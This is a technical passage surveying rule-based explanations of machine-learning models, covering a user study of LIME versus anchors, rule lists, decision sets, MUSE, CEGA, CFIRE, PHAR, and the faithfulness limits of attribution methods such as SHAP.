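The study with real people had 26 participants, all with some training in machine learning. It used the income and reoffending data and a model that answers questions about images. For the two datasets, participants first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. For each of two images, they predicted the image model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. They could always choose "I don't know". In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of predictions that were right, and the second is the percentage of cases for which participants made a prediction.

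| Explanations seen | Income | Reoffending | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | | |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | | |

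Participants also made predictions faster with anchors, taking 3.7 to 14.4 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 8.6 to 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

Multiplying the two numbers in a cell gives the approximate share of all cases that participants predicted correctly. For the first image, this was 41% with LIME and 30% with an anchor. But LIME users were wrong in about 30% of all cases, and anchor users in about 2%. Anchors mainly helped people know when to say "I don't know", which matters most when a wrong guess has serious consequences.

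The individual figures are uncertain because only about 13 people saw each kind of explanation for each dataset. The perfect score on the income data comes from roughly 56 predictions. On the reoffending data, people predicted as accurately after one LIME explanation as after one anchor, and used the LIME explanation for more than twice as many cases, but their accuracy fell by 25 points after a second LIME explanation. Accuracy with anchors never fell below 87%, while accuracy with LIME ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%, and this overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure.

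### Narrow and conflicting anchors

Some anchors are too specific to be useful. In one of Ribeiro's examples, a model gives a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his data would reverse the prediction, so the anchor fixes nine of the twelve columns, including his race and occupation. It applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro recommends a LIME explanation in such cases, because it at least shows which features count for and against the prediction.

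In *The Shape of Explanations*, Mullins (2023) uses topology to show when a classifier's prediction is constant in some region around each input, except for a negligible set of inputs such as the points exactly on a decision boundary. He conjectures that all classifiers in practical use meet this condition. If so, nearly every input has an anchor, but the result does not establish how much that anchor covers.

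Two anchors can also apply to the same input and predict different classes. Ribeiro considers this unlikely because anchors have high precision. If both anchors have a precision of at least 95% under the same distribution, every input in their overlap is an error for at least one of them, so

$$P(A \wedge B) \le 0.05\,\big[\mathrm{cov}(A) + \mathrm{cov}(B)\big].$$

Two anchors that each cover 10% of the inputs could then conflict on at most 1%. This bound does not apply to text, because each anchor has its own perturbation distribution, centred on its own input.

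Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, tested for such conflicts and found that the anchor method does not prevent them. They checked whether any possible input could satisfy both conditions, so they also counted conflicts that may never occur in real data. A large collection of anchors therefore may not give one consistent description of the model.

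Günther and colleagues find that anchors, like SHAP values, are informative for shallow decision trees but not for arbitrary ones. A precision of 95% allows exceptions, and in a complicated tree these can lie anywhere in the region, so a reader cannot rule out odd behaviour at any particular point. A precision of exactly 100% would rule it out, but a search based on random samples cannot establish that the precision is 100%.

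### Rule lists

A **rule list** is an ordered series of if-then-else rules that predicts an output. The first rule whose condition holds gives the prediction, and a final "else" takes all remaining cases. CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues introduced in 2017, finds the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With *λ* = 0.01, a list with three rules and a 10% error rate scores 0.13, and a fourth rule is worth adding only if it lowers that rate by more than one percentage point.

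CORELS builds lists from the top. Once an early rule has classified a case, later rules cannot change the result, so the early rule's errors are permanent. If the errors and penalty of an unfinished list already exceed the score of the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with the same rules. This lets it prove that its answer is the best possible without trying every list. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions that the user supplied.

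A rule list can be trained on true labels and used as the model itself, or trained on another model's predictions and used as a stand-in for that model. Ribeiro and colleagues object to stand-ins because a short list cannot reproduce everything a complex model does, and the user cannot tell where the two differ. They also think very few interpretable rule systems suit text or images, which have too many possible features. A rule list used as the model itself avoids the first problem because there is no other model to misrepresent, but it still has to be accurate enough for the task.

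An ExSum union with precedence has a similar structure to a rule list. The applicable rule with the highest precedence is used, and the catch-all rule serves as the final "else". But a rule list applies a single rule to a whole review, while the union assigns a rule to each word, so a six-word review may involve six rules.

In both forms, a rule applies only when its own test succeeds and the tests of all the rules above it fail. This can make it difficult to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a list's prediction. Siala and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A list of four rules is still easy to follow, but one with hundreds may not be, even if every rule is short.

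### Decision sets and MUSE

Unlike a rule list, a **decision set** has no order. Each rule has its own condition and predicted class, a default rule handles inputs that no other rule covers, and a tie-breaking method settles conflicts. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec choose rules from a pool of candidates by balancing accuracy against the number of rules, their length and their overlap. They aim to let someone read one rule without reading the others.

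This works only if rules for different classes do not overlap. Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule applies to an input and no rule for another class can apply alongside it, the features in the rule are enough to guarantee the prediction. If the rules also contain no redundant conditions, none of these features can be left out.

They then measured overlap in decision sets produced by two existing programs. With Orange, about half of all pairs of rules that predicted different outcomes could apply to the same input. With Boomer, the figure was 99%, which is expected because the program deliberately adds up the votes of many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. Neither program is the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which penalises overlap directly. Still, the figures show that reading unordered rules one at a time can be misleading.

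MUSE, which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues published in 2019, uses decision sets to imitate an existing model. Its rules have two levels. An outer condition picks out a subspace, such as reviews that contain a negation word, and inner rules predict the model's output there. For example, an inner rule might predict "positive" if the review also contains a negative adjective. MUSE selects rules by balancing agreement with the model against overlap and complexity, and the user can say which features the outer conditions should involve.

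MUSE's outer condition resembles the first split in Zhou and colleagues' question-pair rules, which separates pairs the model predicts to be equivalent from the others. But MUSE cannot split on the model's prediction, because its inner rules have to predict it.

### One review in three forms

Suppose that a classifier calls "This movie is not bad." positive. Its anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". A rule list that imitates the classifier might read as follows (the list is invented):

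1. If the review contains "not" and "bad", predict "positive".
2. Otherwise, if it contains a negation word, predict "negative".
3. Otherwise, if it contains a strongly negative adjective, predict "negative".
4. Otherwise, predict "positive".

For the attribution rules, take the ranges that Zhou and colleagues found for their film-review model: -1 to 0.002 for negation words and -1 to -0.06 for strongly negative adjectives. A reader who has only these rules can predict the following about new reviews:

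| New review | Anchor | Rule list | Attribution rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The acting is not bad." | positive | positive | "not" at most 0.002, "bad" at most -0.06 |
| "The plot is dull." | no prediction | negative | "dull" at most -0.06 |
| "Not one dull moment." | no prediction | negative | "not" at most 0.002, "dull" at most -0.06 |
| "Not a bad cast, but a dull plot." | positive | positive | "not" at most 0.002, "bad" and "dull" at most -0.06 |

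The anchor does not apply to two of the reviews. The list gives a prediction for every review, including "Not one dull moment.", for which a good classifier would probably predict a different label. The anchor predicts "positive" for the last review, but that review is longer than any altered copy of the original, so the 95% offers little assurance. Swapping the first two rules of the list would turn every "not bad" into a negative prediction, much as a change of ranking does in an ExSum union.

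Readers cannot tell from the attribution rules which class the model predicts. In "This movie is not bad.", "movie" is a zero-sentiment word with a range of -0.15 to 0.15. If "this", "is" and the full stop count as stop words, their average range is -0.07 to 0.12. All six ranges add up to a total between -2.36 and 0.45. This total is the change in the prediction, apart from the scale, so under the rules the prediction could move in either direction.

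The attribution rules may also be wrong about this review, since "not bad" may be an exception to the negation rule. The anchor handles this case because it treats the two words together. But the attribution rules show roughly how far "dull" moves the score, which neither the anchor nor the list can do.

### Coverage, precision and validity

For rules about the output, coverage means the share of inputs that satisfy a condition. In ExSum, it means the share of explained units to which a rule applies. Suppose every review has 20 words and a quarter of the reviews contain one negation word. The output rule "if a review contains a negation word, predict 'negative'" has 25% coverage, while an attribution rule for those same negation words has 1.25%.

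Coverage, the share of inputs a rule applies to, can also be measured in different ways. Ribeiro uses altered copies of inputs when searching for an anchor and real test cases when evaluating it. Mullins leaves the user to choose how to measure the size of a region, and shows how that choice can fail. For example, a user who doesn't know the distribution of the data might measure size by volume. The conditions "income above $50,000" and "income above $90,000" would then both have infinite size, so their coverage could not be used to determine which is broader.

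Precision and validity are conditional probabilities of different events. Precision is the chance that an altered input keeps its predicted class when it satisfies the anchor, while validity concerns the attribution values of the words a rule covers. An anchor precision of 95% therefore cannot be compared with a validity of 90%.

Anchors have no counterpart to sharpness. The predicted class is fixed, so nobody can raise precision by making the prediction vaguer, but an anchor can still be uninformative. If 94% of all altered copies keep the original class, an anchor with 95% precision improves on that by only one point. Reporting precision minus the share of all copies that keep the class would show this, as the gain over chance does for attribution rules.

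| Form | Condition applies to | Predicts | Scope | Conflicts | Scores | Needs an explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | an input | a class | inputs similar to one case | no built-in method | precision, share of inputs covered | no |
| Rule list | an input | a class | all inputs | first rule that applies | errors, number of rules | no |
| Decision set | an input | a class | all inputs | tie-breaking | accuracy, overlap, size | no |
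| MUSE | a subspace, then an input | an existing model's class | all inputs, by subspace | tie-breaking | agreement with the model, overlap, size | no |
| ExSum union | a feature in its context | a range of attribution values | all explained units | precedence or intersection | share of units covered, validity, sharpness | yes |

### Whether attribution rules capture more

Zhou and colleagues support their claim with the question pairs, where unmatched words mostly supported a prediction of "different" and matching words had similar attribution values.

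Rules about the output can express something close to the first finding. A decision set could contain the rule "if a noun in one question has no match in the other, predict 'different'". This rule needs a descriptor for unmatched words, as the attribution rules did. An ordinary text anchor is less suitable because its conditions name particular words. It might show that "travel" in both questions is enough for the prediction "equivalent", but not the general pattern.

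The second finding is that both occurrences of "travel" matter about equally. Rule lists and decision sets cannot express this, because their rules only assign a class to each input. The claim is therefore correct for rules of this kind.

Someone could also test this behaviour without attribution values, by deleting the first "travel", recording the change in the predicted probability, then putting the word back and doing the same with the second. LIME and SHAP compute their values from the model's outputs on altered inputs, so rules about those values are indirect statements about the outputs. For some patterns, comparing two outputs directly would be enough.

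Rules about the output also capture things that attribution rules miss. An anchor can describe the joint effect of "not" and "bad", whereas an attribution method that gives each word one number has to divide that effect between them. The two kinds of rule overlap, but neither can express everything the other can.

Anyone can check a rule about the output without trusting an explainer. To test the "not bad" anchor, a user collects real reviews that contain both words, runs the model on them and counts the positive predictions. The validity of an attribution rule shows only that the explainer's values follow a pattern, and Sarpong and Commey stress that those values depend on choices such as how LIME generates its altered inputs. Anchors depend on a similar choice, but a count on real reviews avoids it, provided enough reviews satisfy the condition.

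### Choosing a form

Anchors suit someone who wants to understand one decision and recognise others like it, especially if "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. A rule list makes most sense as the model itself, when the data is a table with a few meaningful columns. Decision sets are better when people will quote single rules, for instance to an applicant who was refused a loan, but someone should first check the rules for overlap. MUSE suits questions about subgroups, such as how a model treats older patients.

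Attribution rules are most useful for influences that rarely decide the outcome. Suppose a model lowers the score of every review containing "she" by 0.02. Few reviews lie close enough to the decision boundary for this to change their class, so a short list of output rules would probably omit the word. An attribution rule for female pronouns could reveal the pattern, as long as the explainer measures such small effects reliably.

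When a protected feature affects the class, an anchor can show the effect in a form that is easy to check. One of Ribeiro's anchors for the reoffending model predicts a new arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro concludes that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. But according to Amoukou and Brunel, anchors tend to include more features than necessary, so the anchor alone does not prove that race was needed for this prediction. Removing race from the condition and measuring the precision again would show how much race contributes.

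## Rules built from attributions that predict the class

CEGA, CFIRE and PHAR build rules from the attribution values of many inputs, as ExSum does, but their rules predict the model's class, as anchors and rule lists do. They use these values mainly to choose which features belong in a rule, so applying the finished rule to a new case doesn't require an explainer.

### CEGA and the direction of a rule

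*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) describes CEGA, which was first presented at a conference in 2022. For every case, CEGA makes one list per class and enters each feature in the list of the class that its attribution value favours, leaving out features with negligible attribution values. An entry includes the feature's value, such as "purpose = new car" for a loan. CEGA then finds entries that often occur together with a class through association rule mining, a technique that retailers use to find products that people often buy together.

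An association rule can run in two directions. A **discriminative rule** runs from features to a class, and its confidence is the probability of the class given the features. A **characteristic rule** runs from a class to features, and its confidence is the probability of the features given the class. Suppose each class has 100 lists, and an entry appears in 90 of the "bad" lists and 60 of the "good" ones. The characteristic rule "if bad, then this entry" has a confidence of 90%, but the discriminative rule "if this entry, then bad" has a confidence of 90/150, or 60%.

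On German loan data, CEGA with SHAP linked the class "bad" to "purpose = new car" with a confidence of 98.7% and to "purpose = education" with 99.3%. These must be shares of lists rather than of applicants, because a loan has only one purpose. If not buying a new car counts in an applicant's favour, CEGA enters "purpose = new car" in their "bad" list. A confidence near 100% therefore means that, in the attribution values, a new car nearly always counts against an applicant, even if few applicants want one.

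Alkhatib and colleagues tested CEGA on 20 datasets with two classes. It produced 3 to 20 rules, compared with 9 to 842 for Anchors, and matched the model's predictions about as well. Characteristic rules also matched them better than discriminative rules, although the researchers had tuned the confidence threshold only for the characteristic rules. They predicted the class using naive Bayes, a formula that combines the evidence from all the rules. The scores therefore measure the rules and the formula together, and a person reading a single rule may predict less well. *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones* adds that more complex rule models handle missing data better.

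### How CFIRE builds its rules

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, present a method for numerical tables with any number of classes. It treats each class separately:

1. Collect the inputs that the model assigns to the class and compute their attribution values.
2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values for that input, and mark a feature as important if its absolute share is above 1%.
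3. Find the combinations of important features that occur in at least 1% of these inputs.
4. For each combination, fit boxes around the inputs, where a box gives an interval for every feature in the combination.
5. Select a small number of boxes that together contain the inputs of the class.

Finding the smallest set of boxes that separates the classes perfectly is computationally hard, so the last two steps settle for a good solution.

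The third step can produce a huge number of feature sets, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. If 20 features are often important together, they have more than a million frequent subsets. CFIRE therefore keeps only the **closed frequent feature sets**. A frequent set is closed if adding any other feature would make it occur in fewer inputs.

Müller and colleagues illustrate this with six inputs and five features, *a* to *e*. The important features of the six inputs are *bce*, *abde*, *abde*, *abce*, *abcde* and *bcd*. If a set must occur in at least half of the inputs, 19 sets are frequent, but only seven are closed:

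| Closed set | Inputs that contain it | Frequent sets that occur in exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 6 | *b* |
| *be* | 5 | *e*, *be* |
| *bc* | 4 | *c*, *bc* |
| *bd* | 4 | *d*, *bd* |
| *abe* | 4 | *a*, *ab*, *ae*, *abe* |
| *bce* | 3 | *ce*, *bce* |
| *abde* | 3 | *ad*, *de*, *abd*, *ade*, *bde*, *abde* |

Whenever *d* and *e* are both important in this example, *a* and *b* are too. The set *de* therefore picks out the same three inputs as *abde*, so CFIRE loses none of them by dropping *de*. A box based on *abde* is also more specific, because it limits four features instead of two. CEGA's program instead avoids the explosion by allowing at most three features per set. Müller and colleagues argue that this makes its rules too general, since a box with three features places no limit on the others.

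CFIRE fits the smallest box that contains all the class's inputs in which every feature of the closed set is important. Each interval of the box runs from a feature's lowest to its highest value among these inputs. If inputs from other classes also fall inside the box, a decision tree with at most seven levels cuts it into smaller boxes that exclude most of them. CFIRE deliberately leaves some errors, because a tree that removed them all would probably overfit.

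CFIRE then chooses boxes greedily, much as submodular pick chooses explanations. At each step it adds the box that contains the most inputs not already in a chosen box. The finished rule assigns an input to the class if the input lies in any chosen box. CFIRE uses attribution values to select the features and inputs for each box, but whether an input lies in a finished box depends only on the input's own values.

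### Rules for blood donors

One of the datasets concerns blood donors, and the task is to predict whether a person gave blood in a certain period. The columns include the total amount of blood given, the number of months since the last donation (recency) and the number since the first (time). For one neural network, the three methods produced these rules:

| Method | Did not donate | Donated |
|---|---|---|
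| CFIRE | amount from 250 to 4,250 | recency from 1 to 4 and amount from 1,250 to 8,500 |
| Anchors | recency above 4.03, or amount up to 997, or time above 50.1 | recency up to 4.03 and amount above 1,930; or recency up to 4.03, amount above 997 and time up to 50.1 |
| CEGA | time from 14.8 to 42.4 | number of donations from 5.4 to 8.9 |

CFIRE's rules are short, but they overlap. A donor who last gave blood three months ago and has given 2,000 in total satisfies both rules. In that case, CFIRE uses whichever matching box was more accurate on the data, so a reader needs to know each box's accuracy as well as its limits. A donor who last gave ten months ago and has given 5,000 satisfies neither rule.

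CFIRE's intervals all have a lower and an upper bound, while those from Anchors often have only one. Müller and colleagues prefer two bounds because a rule learned from data should not imply that the model behaves the same way for every larger value. The drawback is that a new case slightly outside the observed values gets no prediction.

For this example, Müller and colleagues give the two CFIRE rules a precision of 0.933 and an F1 score of 0.835 in one place, but 0.911 and 0.899 in another. The first pair also appears beside a rule set for iris flowers, so it may be a copying error.

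### The comparison on 700 networks

Müller and colleagues used 14 datasets, seven with two classes and seven with more, and trained 50 neural networks on each. Testing many networks matters because equally accurate networks can reach the same prediction for different reasons, so a method that works for one may fail for another. For every network, they ran CFIRE with three explainers, Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and kept the most accurate result. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from a neutral input to the actual one.

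They compared CFIRE with CEGA and with two versions of Anchors. One version could use only as many terms as CFIRE had used, where a term is a single box or anchor. The other could add terms until its coverage stopped rising. Precision measures how often the rules match the network's class in cases where they apply, and the F1 score also reflects how many cases they cover. The table gives average F1 scores for six of the datasets, with the average number of terms in brackets:

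| Dataset | CFIRE | Anchors, same size | Anchors, unlimited | CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.93 (4.4) | 0.71 (4.1) | 0.90 (5.6) | 0.09 (2.2) |
| Home credit | 0.86 (14) | 0.56 (14) | 0.89 (68) | 0.20 (4.0) |
| Spam | 0.87 (9.2) | 0.45 (8.7) | 0.76 (22) | 0.29 (8.4) |
| Beans, seven classes | 0.91 (35) | 0.80 (35) | 0.87 (64) | – |
| Wine, three classes | 0.66 (4.3) | 0.50 (4.3) | 0.87 (10) | – |
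| Vehicles, four classes | 0.55 (19) | 0.57 (19) | 0.61 (37) | – |

CFIRE had a higher average F1 score than size-limited Anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets, all except vehicles. On five of those 13, the difference was within the variation between networks. CFIRE's advantage comes largely from coverage, because size-limited Anchors had higher precision on four datasets. Unlimited Anchors outperformed CFIRE on eight datasets. Müller and colleagues report that it used up to three times as many terms as CFIRE, but by their own averages it used nearly five times as many on the home-credit data.

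CFIRE does worst when it has few inputs to learn from. On the wine dataset, it built its rules from only 36 cases in three classes. Its precision was 0.85 but its F1 score was 0.66, which suggests that tight boxes around so few cases left out many new ones. Müller and colleagues suggest generating artificial cases and running the model on them, as Anchors does.

CFIRE failed to give a usable result, meaning at least one rule for every class and better precision than chance, for 13 of the 700 networks. Unlimited Anchors failed for 65 and size-limited Anchors for 564. The last figure is partly due to the size limit, which was the number of terms CFIRE needed. A method that selects anchors for all classes together can reach that limit before it selects any for a small class. CFIRE's F1 score varied little across networks, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 on every dataset except wine.

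CEGA's poor scores call for more caution. On the blood-donor and spam data, Alkhatib and colleagues had reported F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.90 for CEGA with Anchors as the explainer, compared with 0.09 and 0.29 in Müller and colleagues' study. The three-feature limit alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Alkhatib and colleagues explained a different kind of model, built from many decision trees, and combined the rules using naive Bayes, whereas Müller and colleagues applied the rules literally. The comparison shows that CEGA's rules work badly when used this way, but it doesn't show that they contain little information.

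CFIRE was also not compared with a decision tree fitted directly to the network's predictions. Such a tree would use no attribution values, so comparing the two would show how much those values contribute to CFIRE's accuracy.

CFIRE took between 4 and 290 seconds on average to extract its candidate rules for a network, including the time for all three explainers. Anchors was about half a second faster on the blood-donor data and between 3 and 113 times slower on the other datasets. The gap grows with the number of columns. On two datasets with about 1,000 inputs each, one with 9 columns and one with 57, CFIRE took 102 and 192 seconds, while Anchors took 397 seconds and more than two hours.

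### The effect of the explainer

Different explainers often lead CFIRE to different rules for the same network. With LIME, the blood-donor network got the two rules given earlier. Integrated Gradients produced these instead:

- did not donate: recency from 0 to 23 and time from 2 to 98
- donated: amount from 4,625 to 8,500

The two sets have almost the same precision (0.911 and 0.904) and F1 score (0.899 and 0.895). But recency appears only in the donor rule in one set and only in the non-donor rule in the other. Someone who wanted to know how the network uses recency could not use these scores to choose between the sets.

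For a network that classifies iris flowers, LIME led to a single box for the species *setosa*, based on petal length and width. Integrated Gradients led to three intervals of sepal width: 3.05 to 3.15, 3.35 to 3.7 and 3.85 to 4.2. A flower with a sepal width of 3.25 falls in a gap between intervals. The network is unlikely to make this distinction, and the gaps probably come from fitting a decision tree to 38 flowers.

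Müller and colleagues found that one explainer gave the best F1 score, precision, coverage and size together for only 120 of 696 networks. Kernel SHAP was that explainer in 52% of those cases. Used alone, however, it left 95 of the 700 networks without usable rules, compared with 50 for LIME and 26 for Integrated Gradients. Running all three and keeping the most accurate result makes CFIRE much more reliable at predicting the class, but it doesn't show which explainer was right about the important features.

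The researchers also checked whether the rules still agreed with the explanations on new cases. For cases where the rules and the network predicted the same class, they calculated the share of the applicable rule's features that the explainer had marked as important. CFIRE's average was between 0.70 and 0.99, depending on the dataset. With LIME alone, the average fell as low as 0.31.

High agreement can occur by chance. If an explainer marks 90% of the columns as important, a rule with randomly chosen columns would score about 0.9. This is a concern with a 1% threshold, especially for the iris data, which has only four columns. The low scores are easier to interpret because they show that a box can correctly predict the class of new cases in which most of the box's features have almost no attribution.

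### Merging rules for time series

*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* applies a similar idea to series of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat at 96 points in time. Each point is a feature. PHAR marks the points whose absolute attribution values exceed a percentile threshold. Unlike CFIRE, which fits its intervals to existing cases, PHAR then varies the measurements at all the marked points, runs the model on the altered series and finds an interval for each point that preserves the predicted class.

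PHAR produces one rule per series and explainer, so one heartbeat can have a rule from SHAP, another from LIME and a third from Anchors, which supplies rules directly. PHAR can merge them into one. The researchers tried several ways of doing this on 43 datasets, although computing time limited them to ten datasets on which they could run all three explainers. The table shows the medians after merging, with the medians for the original rules on the same datasets in brackets:

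| Way of merging | Confidence (%) | Coverage (%) | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best rule | 97 (85) | 11 (17) | 27.5 (23.6) |
| Keep all conditions | 94 (85) | 6 (17) | 42.6 (23.6) |
| Keep only shared conditions | 83 (85) | 16 (17) | 6.1 (23.6) |
| Weighted vote on each condition | 88 (85) | 17 (17) | 23.9 (23.6) |
| Lasso, separately for each series | 88 (84) | 17 (18) | 5.1 (10.7) |
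| Lasso, for the whole dataset | 68 (85) | 34 (19) | 1.0 (9.3) |

Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, gives the most useful result when applied to each series. It removes conditions that add little, which halves the length of the rules and slightly raises their confidence, with no significant loss of coverage. Keeping all conditions makes the rules longer, and also narrower because a series has to satisfy every condition. Keeping only shared conditions often leaves none, and it produced rules for only 70% of the series.

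Part of the gain from keeping the best rule is automatic, because that rule is chosen for having the highest measured confidence. The researchers also describe using test data both to tune the thresholds and to score the rules. If they used the same series for both, all the scores for SHAP and LIME are somewhat too favourable.

Perfect confidence can mean little when a rule covers very few cases, as in an example from ECG200, a dataset of 200 heartbeats. For one heartbeat, Anchors produced a rule with two conditions, 90% confidence and 20% coverage. The rule built from SHAP attributions had 14 conditions and the one built from LIME had 36, both with 100% confidence and 2% coverage. A quarter of the heartbeats were in the test set, so 2% coverage is a single heartbeat, presumably the one the rule was meant to explain.

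The PHAR paper presents its method as comparable to Anchors and claims that it covers more instances. On the ten datasets with results for all three explainers, median coverage was 20% for Anchors, 12% for PHAR with LIME and 9% for PHAR with SHAP, although with so few datasets these differences could be chance. Anchors also needed fewer conditions, about two per rule compared with 13 for PHAR with LIME and 7 for PHAR with SHAP. PHAR's clearer advantages are that it scales better to long series and gives both ends of each interval, which makes a rule easy to draw on top of the signal. Nobody has yet tested whether heart specialists or other experts find such drawings helpful.

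### What thresholding removes

A threshold reduces each attribution value to important or not important. Suppose four features of one input have shares of 70%, -20%, 8% and 2%, and the same features of another input have shares of 3%, 3%, 4% and 90%. CFIRE marks all four as important in both inputs, so it treats the two explanations as identical. The finished rule gives an interval for each feature but doesn't show that the fourth feature's share was 2% for the first input and 90% for the second.

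CFIRE and PHAR also discard the sign of each attribution, because they apply their thresholds to absolute values. In the first input, the second feature counted against the predicted class, but it can still become a condition in the rule for that class. A reader would naturally take every condition in the rule for donors as a reason why the model predicts a donation, when some may count against it. CEGA keeps part of this information, because the sign determines which class's list a feature enters, but it also discards the size.

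Other global summaries lose different information. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the usual SHAP ranking averages the absolute SHAP values for each feature, which keeps their size but drops their sign. Averaging signed values only partly solves this, because opposite effects cancel out. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this by switching off signals inside a language model. SHAP values for single sentences predicted the direction of the effects better than averages over many sentences did.

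The loss matters less if the rules will replace the model. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) uses attributions to help choose the features and thresholds for medical decision trees, then trains the trees independently and scores them on held-out data. A doctor using such a tree needs to know how accurate it is, not how strongly each feature influenced another model.

Someone who wants to understand the original model can use CFIRE's boxes, like regions, as applicability conditions for ExSum rules. The rules' predicted ranges would restore the size and sign of the attributions, but they might be uninformative. On one breast-cancer dataset, LIME marked only 31% of the features in the applicable rules as important for new cases, so most of the attributions those ranges had to include would be close to zero.

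## What a valid rule shows about the model

Coverage, validity and sharpness score a rule against the attribution values an explainer returns. Unless the rule's conditions refer to the model's prediction, the model affects the scores only through those values. A high-scoring rule therefore describes the explainer's output well. It describes the model well only if the explainer is faithful, meaning that its attribution values correctly reflect what the model computes.

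### An explainer that always returns zero

Suppose an explainer returns zero for every feature of every input without ever running the model. A single catch-all rule can predict this:

$$a(u) = 1, \qquad b(u) = \{0\}.$$

*ExSum* does not score this rule, but its definitions determine the result. The rule covers every unit and is right about every unit. Sharpness removes the unit's own value from the range before measuring it, which here leaves an empty set:

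$$\kappa = 1, \qquad \nu = P(0 \in \{0\}) = 1, \qquad \sigma = 1 - P_E\big(\{0\} \setminus \{0\}\big) = 1 - P_E(\emptyset) = 1.$$

The rule gets 100% on all three scores for any model, including one that guesses at random.

Without the removal, sharpness and the gain over chance would both be zero. But changing the formula would not solve the problem. An explainer could look up each word in a sentiment dictionary and return the score it finds there, without ever running the model. A rule that predicts exactly that score would always be right, and it would also be sharp if few words share a score. The output would look sensible, with high values for "flawless" and low ones for "dull". No score based on attribution values alone can show that the explainer never ran the model.

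Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah anticipate this objection. They describe all-zero attributions as "trivially understandable but completely wrong", and contrast them with a full trace of the model's computation, which is perfectly correct but almost impossible to understand. They treat faithfulness and understandability as separate requirements, both necessary, and ExSum measures only understandability. Zhou calls the two orthogonal and equally important.

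The two requirements can also conflict. If a decision tree first splits on a feature at the value 3, inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, so a faithful explainer may give them very different attributions. An explainer that gave them similar attributions would be less faithful, but its output would be easier to capture in a rule. The scores are therefore useful for comparing rules about one explainer's output, but a poor basis for choosing the explainer.

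### Tests with a known answer

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the correct attribution values for an ordinary model. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), a group that included all three ExSum researchers, avoided this problem by changing the training data. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random and altered every image labelled positive, for instance with a watermark. Only the alteration then predicted the label, so a model with over 95% accuracy had to be using the altered region, and a faithful explainer should place nearly all of its attribution there.

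SHAP did best of the five methods, which included LIME. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in regions covering 40% of the image, while a random map would have placed 40% there. The methods were often better at showing that a model relied on the presence of a watermark than at showing that it relied on the absence of one.

For text, the researchers assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. They then examined its attention weights, internal numbers that some researchers read as attribution values. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. A rule that articles get about as much attention as other words would have looked reasonable on average, but it would have led a reader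 to conclude, wrongly, that the model did not rely on articles more than on other words.

These text experiments did not include SHAP or LIME, so they do not show how wrong the values for the film reviews might be. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the explainer highlights it. Someone writing ExSum rules could do the same by planting a cue in the film reviews, retraining the classifier and writing a rule for the cue. If the rule's range hardly differed from the range for stop words, the explainer would be unsuitable for finding such cues.

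### Models that share attribution values

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what attribution values can reveal when the explainer is complete and linear, as SHAP is. An explainer is complete if its values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the value it would get if its part of the model stood alone.

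A model with a single feature shows the difficulty. Its SHAP value is simply the prediction minus the average prediction, so an input with an average prediction gets a value of zero, however steeply the output rises or falls around it. The general theorem concerns any moderately flexible class of models. For any attribution value and any behaviour near an input, the class contains a model that has both. Someone who wants to tell from the attribution values whether raising a feature raises the output therefore faces the limit

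$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of being right about models of each kind. A coin toss achieves the same.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. In one very simple family of models, the sign of the value gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP came close to random guessing, both at finding the direction of an effect and at finding features the model was sensitive to. LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

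These results do not apply directly to the film reviews. The proof assumes features with more than a few possible values, whereas a word is either present or absent. It also concerns conclusions drawn from a single input, while a rule is based on thousands. LIME, which supplied the values for the question pairs, is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. The practical advice from Bilodeau and colleagues still applies, however. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question.

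### Recent evidence on faithfulness

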